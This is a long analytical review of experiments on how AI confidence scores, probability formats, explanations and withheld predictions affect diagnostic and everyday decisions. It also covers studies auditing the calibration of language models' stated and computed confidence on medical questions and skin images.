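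Half the students saw a single recommended drug. The other half saw GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. About half of each group also read a paragraph of medical reasoning supporting the advice. The table shows accuracy, measured as the share of a student's points placed on the right drug in the final allocation.

| Advice | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong | All cases |
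|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| One drug, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

The first two rows show the effect of the probability format alone. Students given probabilities did 7.8 points better when the advice was wrong and 3.3 points worse when it was right. GPT-4o was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects almost cancelled out, and overall accuracy was the same within the margin of error.

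This measure of accuracy favours overconfident students. A student who put all 100 points on GPT-4o's first choice every time would average 73.4%, higher than any of the four groups. A student who put 73.4 points on that choice and divided the rest equally among the other four drugs would be perfectly calibrated about GPT-4o but would average only 56%. Students were paid under a different rule, which rewards honest probabilities, and the second student would earn more under it (about 1.56 yuan per case, against 1.47). The probability format seemed to lower accuracy by 3.3 points, but some of that difference may be sensible hedging.

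The gain on wrong advice is also hard to interpret, because the format gave students a second drug as well as the percentages. When GPT-4o's first choice was wrong, its second may have been right, and a student who copied a 70–30 split would then have put 30 points on the right drug. Khanna and colleagues treat the two formats as carrying the same information, assuming that GPT-4o is equally reliable in every case and that its errors are spread evenly across the other four drugs, but naming a second drug doesn't fit that assumption. A group that saw two drugs without percentages would have shown how much the percentages contributed.

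### Whether the percentages meant anything

Khanna and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4o's percentages were calibrated, but a note to one of their policy calculations gives some evidence. GPT-4o was right in 74.4% of the cases where its confidence was above 85%, which made up 52% of all cases. (The paper also calls this cut-off the 85th percentile, but no more than 15% of cases can lie above that.) Since GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time overall, it must have been right in about 72% of the remaining cases.

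On these figures, the high percentages were at least 10 points too high, and advice with a high percentage was hardly more likely to be right than advice with a lower one. The two percentages in the published example also add up to 100, which leaves no probability for the other three drugs. Such numbers can be calibrated only if the right drug is always among the top two.

Students therefore had little to learn from the percentage in any particular case, and they seem to have responded with general caution. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate each student must have believed GPT-4o to be, assuming that she revised her estimates by Bayes' rule. Without explanations, students who saw one drug acted as if GPT-4o were 90% accurate when it was right and 80% accurate when it was wrong. Students who saw probabilities acted as if it were 78% and 72% accurate, much closer to the true 73%.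 (These figures are approximate, because the paper's tables disagree about how often the advice in the probability format was wrong. One implies 27% and another 34%.)

The format corrected much of the students' excess trust, but it lowered their trust in right advice at least as much as in wrong advice. Before seeing the advice on a case, students given this format also expected to learn less from it than students who were about to see a single drug.

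### What an explanation adds

Across both formats, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when GPT-4o was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the fluency of language models, which can generate equally persuasive explanations for wrong and right drugs. Their theory assumes this, and they did not have anyone rate the explanations. Accuracy fell mainly among students who had started out right. When these students saw wrong advice, they ended with 35.7% of their points on the right drug without an explanation and 21.3% with one.

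Khanna and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities made students more susceptible to persuasive but wrong explanations, the opposite of what they had predicted. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in the probability format and 3.1 points in the single-drug format. They suggest that a student who reads "70%" stays doubtful until an explanation convinces them that the wrong drug is right.

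The evidence for this interaction is weak. The 3.1-point loss is not statistically significant, and the paper does not test whether the two losses differ in size. The published standard errors give the 3.5-point difference a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 10, so chance could easily have produced it. Students in the probability format also started with higher accuracy. Their accuracy fell from 18.2% to 11.6%, a relative drop of 36%, while the others' fell from 10.4% to 7.3%, a relative drop of 30%.

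Students who read an explanation of wrong advice still did better with probabilities than without them (11.6% against 7.3%), so the data don't show that probabilities make explanations dangerous. They do suggest that an explanation can remove most of the protection that probabilities give against wrong advice, because students who saw wrong advice with both did little better than those who saw a single drug with neither.

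The paper also values different explanation policies at billions of dollars a year. It multiplies the experimental effects by assumed numbers of diagnoses and an assumed cost per error, but the multiplication appears to be wrong. A gain of 3.3 points on 500 million diagnoses at $11,000 per error comes to about $180 billion, not the published $1.82 billion.

### Whether doctors resist wrong explanations better

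*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, also found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. It did not confirm the benefit of correct explanations, which brought no significant improvement over no explanation.

Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave lay people and primary care physicians AI assistance with diagnoses, including explanations from a language model. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice was convincingly explained, and those with more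 clinical experience were more resistant to it. Khanna and colleagues expect busy practitioners to be more susceptible than their students, but this result suggests the opposite.

Some kinds of wrong advice mislead even experienced clinicians. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Their accuracy did not recover even when explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density.

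An explanation can also mislead when everything in it is true. In an experiment on chest X-rays, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that correct explanations led people to agree with an AI system that had reached the wrong conclusion. Explanations full of errors did harm when the system was right. An accurate account of a patient's blood results could similarly mislead a clinician if it recommended the wrong prescription.

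### Hiding wrong predictions from hospital clinicians

Selective prediction would withhold both a wrong prediction and the explanation for it from clinicians. Researchers usually evaluate it by simulation, assuming that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as she would have without any software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine.

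The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, which often results from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians rated how likely each condition was and decided whether to give the standard treatment for it. At least four physicians reviewed each patient's records to determine the correct answers.

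Each clinician judged three patients without software and then six with it. The software scored every condition from 0 to 100, and the researchers had rescaled the scores so that 50 marked the cut-off for a positive prediction. They had set each cut-off so that the software flagged a condition about as often as it occurred, which was in 31% of patients for pneumonia and 8% for COPD. The scores were therefore not calibrated probabilities, and a COPD score of 50 didn't mean the patient had a 50% chance of COPD.

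One group of 125 clinicians saw all the scores. The other 134 clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones. The researchers, not an algorithm, chose which scores to hide by comparing the software's 135 predictions for 45 patients with the known diagnoses. They hid 28 predictions, about 25 of them wrong and 3 right. The table covers only those 28.

| | No software | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
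|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition whom clinicians treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition whom clinicians did not treat for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

An earlier version of the paper gave 66%, 56% and 64% for correct diagnoses, the same pattern. All the estimates are imprecise because the 28 predictions concern only 23 patients. The 95% confidence interval for correct treatment decisions without software is 47% to 75%. Comparisons between columns are more reliable than the percentages themselves because the columns cover largely the same patients.

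Hiding the wrong predictions was clearly better than showing them. Diagnostic accuracy and the rate of needless treatment both returned almost to their levels without software. But clinicians missed just as many treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Compared with having no software, missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a relative increase of 35%. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that was not statistically significant.

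The fall in correct treatment decisions from 62% to 55% was also not significant, and it may be exaggerated. If clinicians wrongly treated 41% of patients without a condition and failed to treat 42% of those with it, about 58% of their decisions should have been correct, rather than 55%. The figures differ because each came from a separate statistical model.

The harm was limited to cases with hidden predictions. For the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were right, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 76% of the time without software, 81% when they saw every score, and 83% when the software hid the unreliable ones. Weighting the two sets by size gives overall accuracies of roughly 73%, 75% and 77%, so by this estimate hiding unreliable predictions still works best overall, even though clinicians miss more treatments in the cases where predictions are hidden.

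### Why silence might count against a disease

Before they started, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferring tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They may still have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. For example, a screen might show a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and only "the model defers to you" for pneumonia. A clinician could easily assume that the tool would have reported pneumonia if the patient had it.

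Jabbour and colleagues offer two related explanations. People tend to judge a possibility as more likely when it comes to mind easily, and showing a score for a condition makes that condition easier to think of. A high score for heart failure also suggests a cause for the patient's breathlessness, so the clinician may see less need to look for a second one.

Clinicians may have learned to interpret a withheld prediction this way from using other software, because a tool that marks suspicious areas on a scan leaves the image unmarked when it finds nothing. Missing marks can mislead experts. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study that included 14 mammograms that an AI system had wrongly classified as negative. Radiologists who read them unaided had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used the system. Unlike Jabbour's system, though, this one had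 given a wrong answer rather than no answer.

By Bayes' rule, a deferral is evidence against pneumonia only if the software defers more often for patients without pneumonia than for patients with it. The clinicians had no information about this, so they had no reason to revise their estimates.

The results don't entirely fit the idea that withholding a prediction made disease seem less likely. If it had, clinicians should also have treated fewer patients who didn't have the condition, but they treated 41% of those patients when predictions were withheld and 40% when they had no software. Withholding predictions may have made clinicians less sure of themselves. On a four-point scale, they rated these cases slightly harder when the software withheld its prediction (1.27) than when they had no software (1.17). Fatigue is another possible explanation, because clinicians always worked without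 the software first.

Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before seemed less affected. Their rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points, from 35% to 37%, compared with 13 points among those who had not. Experience may teach people what a deferral means, but only 78 participants had it, they were more likely to be older, male and physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. Jabbour and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, on a conservation task, in which deferral did limit the harm from wrong predictions. Participants in that experiment saw either the whole output or none of it, so no displayed prediction could draw attention away from a missing one.

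### Showing a score or hiding the prediction

Selective prediction, which withholds uncertain predictions, can hide useful evidence that a clinician could have weighed herself if shown the score. Suppose a calibrated model for a disease with 20% prevalence gives a patient a 40% probability. Its best guess is "no disease", with a confidence of only 60%, so a cautious developer might hide it. But 40% is twice the prevalence. If the clinician's own, independent evidence also puts the patient at 20% and she treats at 25% or above, she should treat if she sees the score but won't if it is hidden. Hiding uncertain predictions can therefore cause missed treatments even if she interprets the missing prediction correctly.

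This argument holds only if she would use the 40% properly. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did worse with middling probabilities, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed hiding the algorithm's output in uncertain cases. Jabbour's result is a reason to test that proposal before relying on it, although a radiologist who gets no output for a patient may behave differently from a clinician who gets two scores out of three.

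The remedies also lead to different errors. In Khanna's experiment, the probability format made students rely less on GPT-4o whether it was right or wrong, so it reduced over-reliance but caused some under-reliance. In Jabbour's experiment, hiding wrong predictions removed the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed ones, so the remaining errors shifted towards false negatives. Jabbour and colleagues consider false negatives more dangerous in respiratory failure, because leaving a severe infection untreated may do more harm than an unnecessary course of antibiotics. The same shift could be acceptable for a condition with a toxic treatment and little danger in waiting.

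No group in either experiment saw a calibrated score, so these results don't show which remedy is better. Both remedies depend on a score that distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones. Jabbour's team looked up the diagnoses instead, but a hospital can't do this for a new patient. Working algorithms do less well. The Stanford AI Lab reports that one for chest X-rays raised average accuracy by abstaining, but did little for patients with untreated fluid around the lungs, the group that mattered most.

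Selective prediction could work badly with GPT-4o's confidence percentages. If a developer hid every recommendation with a confidence of 85% or less, students would lose 48 of every 100 recommendations, of which about 35 were right and 13 wrong. They would still see another 13 wrong ones.

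## What happens when the score is wrong

A clinician who sees a confidence score usually can't tell whether it is calibrated. Researchers have tested how miscalibration affects decisions by changing an AI system's scores while keeping its advice equally accurate. Most participants were lay people doing non-medical tasks, such as recognising a city from a photograph. In most experiments, the score represented the probability that the AI was right, but in two tasks, on rain and on loans, it represented the probability of an event.

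### The same advice at three levels of confidence

Researchers at the National University of Singapore ran two online experiments, each with 126 people who judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then change their own. The AI was right in 70% of tasks in every group, but its average confidence score was 60% for one group of 42, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

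In the first experiment, participants never learned which answers were correct. Most did not notice the miscalibration, and average trust in the AI's predictions was similar across the three groups, at 5.0, 5.2 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale. But overconfident scores led people to accept more wrong advice, and underconfident scores led them to reject more correct advice. Both of these groups improved less than the group with calibrated scores.

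In the second experiment, the researchers told people about the problem. Each participant read that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with a numerical example, and then did ten practice tasks with feedback. The 30 tasks that counted had no feedback. Most participants now recognised which kind of AI they had, but the miscalibrated scores still did harm:

| Average score (AI right 70% of the time) | Switched to the AI's answer | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy |
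|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, described as underconfident | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, described as well calibrated | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, described as overconfident | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

The warning reduced over-reliance on the overconfident AI, but under-reliance rose from 73.2% to 80.4%, and the gain in accuracy did not change significantly. (The researchers define both rates as percentages of tasks, which can't be right, because the AI gave correct advice in only 70% of tasks. The figures fit together if over-reliance is the share of switches that went to a wrong answer, and under-reliance is the share of refusals in which the AI was right.)

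The underconfident group had just read that the AI was right more often than its scores indicated, which is a reason to follow it more. Yet they trusted its predictions less than the calibrated group did and switched to them less often. Participants seem to have taken a warning of either overconfidence or underconfidence as a sign that the AI was poor, so they doubted its answers as well as its scores. The researchers suggest that people judge computers by the social rules they apply to each other, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

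In these experiments, "well calibrated" means only that the average score matched the AI's overall accuracy. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around that average, and the researchers don't report that higher scores went with more correct answers. If they didn't, even the calibrated scores gave participants no help in telling right advice from wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the general level of stated confidence than about scores that distinguish one case from another.

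### Whether people can learn to correct a score

Participants in Singapore received feedback on at most ten cases, so they had little chance of discovering the miscalibration themselves. If an AI's scores show 80% confidence but it is right 70% of the time, someone keeping a perfect record of outcomes would need about 140 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of significance. If the scores show 90% confidence and the AI is still right 70% of the time, they would need about 24 cases to have the same chance.

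Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, made the miscalibration much easier to learn. Their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's answer to which colour was most numerous and its confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. The colours were equally numerous, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time in every group.

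| Type of score | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high scores when the AI is wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct scores that were consistently too high or too low. Li and Steyvers modelled how each person converted the score into a belief about the AI:

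Log-odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the stated confidence

At the start, participants took a score of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time. After 50 trials, the model's average baseline trust implies that they took the same score to mean about 13% when it came from the overconfident AI and 92% when it came from the underconfident one.

The reversed score was much harder. In that group, 44% of participants judged 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials correctly, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Those participants mostly ended up ignoring the score. Some medical displays are also reversed for part of their range. On the scale that van der Zander's endoscopists saw, a lower number beside a benign prediction meant a more reliable prediction.

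The experiment shows what people can learn under very good conditions. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of trials correctly. Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder with delayed or missing feedback, and that their participants had no judgement of their own to combine with the AI's.

### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

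*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with calibrated confidence scores, but by only 2 after they saw advice with miscalibrated scores. The 184 participants each attempted 20 logic puzzles, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence. Everyone saw both kinds of score, on different puzzles.

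The researchers classed each piece of advice separately. Advice counted as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated advice, seven had miscalibrated advice, and the other five had advice with medium confidence.

This differs from the usual meaning of calibration, which describes a set of outputs. If a calibrated AI gives 100 answers a score of 90%, about ten of them will be wrong, and Fregosi and colleagues would class those ten as miscalibrated. Their 18-point difference shows that people followed the labels, because anyone who adopts confident advice and ignores the rest will do well on the first set of puzzles and badly on the second. The difference doesn't show how much a calibrated system would improve on a miscalibrated one. The benefit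 of showing confidence at all is also unknown, because nobody saw advice without a label.

Low confidence on correct advice had the largest effect on reliance. Fregosi and colleagues use an index on which 1 means that people who started with a wrong answer kept it as often as they corrected it. When correct advice came with high confidence, the index was 0.54, so corrections were more common. When it came with low confidence, the index was about 6, so most people kept their wrong answer.

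The experiment may understate the harm from confident wrong advice. In a pilot study, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so they seldom had a correct answer for wrong advice to change. Clinicians who are usually right on their own could be led away from a correct answer more often.

Participants rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), although nobody had told them which was which. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness. But people can often check a puzzle's solution once they see it, so they may have noticed right answers without any sense of calibration. The confidence label made a larger difference, with ratings of 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

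### Calibrated scores that changed nothing

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which recalibrating a real model had no detectable effect. Some participants saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Others played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one. The researchers compared five versions of the scores, with 30 people per version for rain and 35 for loans.

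Calibration did not change how much people said they trusted the model or how closely their actions followed its predictions, but there was little error to remove. The expected calibration error fell from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, a difference that someone who sees 20 cases could hardly notice. Participants did respond to useless scores, giving the lowest trust ratings to a version whose scores were unrelated to the outcomes.

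Another version adjusted the calibrated scores using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and low probabilities were higher. Nizri and colleagues used this formula for the probability that people perceive when they read p:

Perceived probability = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.71

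A stated 90% then feels like 79%, and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The researchers reversed this distortion, showing a calibrated 79% as slightly more than 90% and a calibrated 17% as about 10%. In both tasks, people's actions followed the adjusted scores more closely than the calibrated ones. Reported trust again stayed the same.

Nizri and colleagues attribute the improvement to scores that match how people perceive probability. A simpler explanation is that the adjustment spreads the scores further apart. The right action is clearer when a score is near 0% or 100%, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation even if people read probabilities the same way as before. A higher correlation also doesn't mean better decisions. A clinician who treats patients at a risk of 15% or more, and who reads the numbers literally, would not treat a patient whose calibrated risk is 17% if the screen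 shows 10%.

According to Nizri and colleagues, an early experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing people the AI's confidence helped them match their trust to its reliability, but this was not enough to improve the joint decisions. For that, people also needed knowledge that the AI lacked. Someone who sees a score of 55% can tell that the AI is unsure, but this is of little use if she finds the same case just as hard.

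Scores may also matter less when people have other information about the advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering with AI help, stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### When overstated confidence helps

Miscalibration can also improve decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to date paintings, recognise cities, detect sarcasm and guess incomes. Participants answered, saw advice that was about 80% accurate, and could then revise their answers. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

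People were right 64% to 73% of the time on their own and 74% to 77% after seeing this advice, so they would have done better by always following it. They changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find scores that would produce better final answers:

Log-odds shown = α × original log-odds + β

The formula applies to the answer the AI favours, so it changes the stated confidence but never the recommendation. With α and β both set to 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%. Vodrahalli and colleagues report that advice with overstated confidence improved people's final accuracy and confidence. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, an article about the study, adds that people changed their answers far more often when the stated confidence was 80% to 90%.

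This can work when people rely too little on an adviser who is better than they are. The table assumes yes-or-no questions and a person who is right 70% of the time, with errors that are independent of the AI's. It also assumes that she is as likely to switch to the AI's answer when she is right as when the AI is right.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 questions | AI right | Person right | Final accuracy if she switches in 50% of disagreements | Final accuracy if she switches in 70% |
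|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38 | 24 | 14 | 75% | 77% |
| 60% | 46 | 18 | 28 | 65% | 63% |

Anything that makes her switch more often raises her accuracy in the first row and lowers it in the second. In Singapore, unaided participants averaged 65.1% accuracy and the AI was only about 5 points better, so they had less to gain from switching indiscriminately. Calibrated scores raised participants' accuracy by 12.5 points in the second experiment. That would take them to about 78%, well above the AI's own 70%, so they had more to lose from following it less selectively.

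Only extreme scores would correct for strong under-reaction. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the algorithm's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. In the earlier example, a score of 70% should move a clinician's estimate from 10% to 51%. If she gave the score only a quarter of its proper weight, the screen would have to show more than 99% to move her estimate to 51%. A colleague who took that number literally would think the false-positive risk was under 1%.

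Inflating the score may also fail to address the main reason people under-respond to AI. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people under-responded to AI predictions more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they doubted the AI. Participants also made less effort when the AI's prediction was made with high confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

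### What carries over to clinicians

People who notice a score tend to act on it, so an error in the score can lead to an error in the decision. This is the finding most likely to apply to clinicians too. The size of the effect is much less certain, because clinicians have different knowledge and face different risks than these participants.

Expertise changes how much a clinician can gain from following the AI. In van der Zander's study of bowel polyps, the software was right in an estimated 71% of disagreements, so overstated confidence might have improved the endoscopists' diagnoses. The pharmacists in Lester's experiment were 91% accurate without help, and the software's advice was right for only 82% of vials, so overstated confidence would probably have made them less accurate. A developer who inflated scores would need to know which users that would help, but a trainee and a specialist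 may use the same screen.

Knowing the patient could help clinicians spot a wrong score, but the score may also affect how confident they are in what they know. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that users' self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence. A doctor who becomes surer of a diagnosis for this reason may see less need for another test.

Liability could make clinicians respond to a wrong score more strongly or more cautiously than lay people do. Li and Steyvers paid one cent for each correct judgement, and nobody in these experiments could be sued. A doctor who overrules a recorded score of 95% and misses a cancer may have to defend that decision, so she has a reason to follow an overconfident score even when she doubts it. An underconfident score could give her grounds to reject correct advice. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

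Rare diseases make the errors larger and harder to notice. In Singapore, the overconfident AI claimed 80% confidence when it was right 70% of the time, overstating the odds by a factor of 1.7. Moving a model from a clinic with 20% prevalence to one with 2% can overstate them by a factor of 12, as in the earlier example, where a score of 70% corresponded to a true probability of 16%. A warning label would also need to include the size of the correction. The Singapore participants, who learned only the direction of the error and an example, lost trust in the advice itself.

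Without such a warning, a clinician would be slow to learn from experience that a score is wrong. If an alarm shows a 10% risk and the true risk is 5%, she would need the confirmed outcomes of about 240 alarms to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one alarm a week, that would take more than four and a half years, even if she investigated every one.

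## Whether scores are calibrated where they are used

Most recent audits of confidence in medical AI use exam questions or archived images. They can show how far a model's scores are off on a particular test and whether high scores go with right answers. Whether the scores are correct for a given hospital's patients is a separate question. Researchers have studied this question in detail for an alarm that hundreds of American hospitals use to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

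### Computed and stated confidence

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a question has options A to E, software can read the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. This probability is the model's computed confidence. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90 out of 100". The model generates the "90" like any other text, so it doesn't have to match the computed probability.

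A model's stated confidence also depends on how a developer asks for it. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), the researchers ask the model for a percentage, three guesses with a probability for each, or a verbal rating that they convert to a number, depending on the prompt. In another prompt, they warn the model that it will be punished for a confident wrong answer.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence that nine language models stated with the confidence computed from their token probabilities, using 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam. Typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model. On a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, stated confidence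 scored 0.51 to 0.70 and computed confidence scored 0.70 to 0.87. Computed confidence scored higher in all nine models.

The table shows the difference for three of the models. "High" means above the cut-off that best separated that model's right and wrong answers. The researchers chose each cut-off using the same questions they tested it on, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

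| Model | Right when stated confidence was high | Right when it was low | Right when computed confidence was high | Right when it was low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 79% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 58% | 96% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 58% | 55% | 82% | 45% |

Computed confidence was more informative, but it was not calibrated either. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounded to 100%, so an answer with a computed probability of 97% would fall in the lower group, where only 66% of answers were right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from under 10 percentage points for GPT-4o to more than 40 for Phi-3-Mini.

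*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why models' stated confidence is unreliable. The researchers found that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of how likely an answer is to be right. The activity behind the stated number is almost unrelated to that signal, so hardly any of this information reaches the user. When the researchers adjusted the internal activity so that the stated number followed the signal, the calibration error fell.

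Computed confidence doesn't always perform better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes conflicting results from earlier comparisons and shows that the ranking can change with the measurement method even when the answers are identical. Computed confidence is also harder to get. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither provided token probabilities at the time. It is easiest to interpret when the answer is a single letter. A model that answers in free text may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", so neither phrase's probability reflects the model's full confidence in the diagnosis.

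### Confidence that barely varies

Some newer models state confidence that is fairly close to their accuracy on average. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested each of six models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The expected calibration error ranged from 6.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7 for GPT-4o. Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy (90.4%) but ranked fifth of six on calibration, with an error of 9.4 points.

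Averaged over the models, the calibration error was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. An error of 4.1 points is about as low as this test could show. With 100 questions and 90% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 4 points by chance if its answers were spread evenly over three bands of confidence.

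A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model's confidence helps to find its wrong answers, because even a score that is the same for every case can be well calibrated. Boie and colleagues' main comparison doesn't cover whether confidence helps in this way.

Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, found that the confidence ratings of three AI models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) were nearly constant. They gave the models photographs people had taken of their own skin problems. Each model listed up to three diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Three dermatologists had already rated the same 318 cases in the same way.

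The models' average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. A model that gave most cases a 4 and a few a 5 would produce such figures. Dolphin and Knowles used the dermatologists' confidence to measure how difficult each case was. The correlation between the dermatologists' confidence and the model's was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A clinic that referred patients to a doctor only when the model's confidence was low would miss most of the cases that dermatologists found hard.

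The ratings were also too high. Of the diagnoses rated 5 out of 5, 67% of Gemini's and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's appeared on at least one of the three dermatologists' lists. Agreement was higher for diagnoses with higher ratings, but that result pools all the diagnoses a model listed for each case. A model that rates its second and third choices below its first will produce this pattern even if it can't tell an easy case from a hard one.

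These results don't measure calibration against the true diagnosis, because the dermatologists worked from photographs and often disagreed. In a subset of 78 cases, a dermatologist's first choice matched the leading diagnosis of the other two only 29% of the time. The models were also cheap or mid-priced, so more capable models may do better. The lack of variation in the scores is better supported than the overconfidence, since it doesn't depend on which diagnoses were correct.

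### What training and cut-offs can do

Developers can train a model to state confidence that better matches its accuracy. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) did this with two small models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. They had each model answer every training question ten times and used the share of right answers as the target confidence, so a question it got right seven times had a target of 70%. They then repeated this with the image blacked out or the wrong options replaced. The training penalised the model unless its confidence changed by as much as its accuracy did.

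Across three sets of test questions, the average calibration error fell from 41.6 to 15.5 percentage points for one model, MedGemma, and from 55.8 to 16.9 for the other, Qwen2-VL. The results for MedGemma differed greatly between the sets:

| Test questions | Accuracy after training | Calibration error, before → after | Separation of right from wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training questions | 81% | 14.6 → 18.4 points | 0.63 → 0.93 |
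| New collection, medium difficulty | 46% | 44.5 → 9.7 points | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| New collection, hardest | 23% | 65.6 → 18.4 points | 0.49 → 0.51 |

On the familiar questions, calibration got worse, but the scores became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's confidence averaged about 64% there, although it was right 81% of the time. Because the scores already separate right answers from wrong ones, this underconfidence is easy to correct by raising them. On the hardest questions, the model learned to state lower confidence, which removed most of the calibration error, but its scores were no better than chance at showing which answers were wrong.

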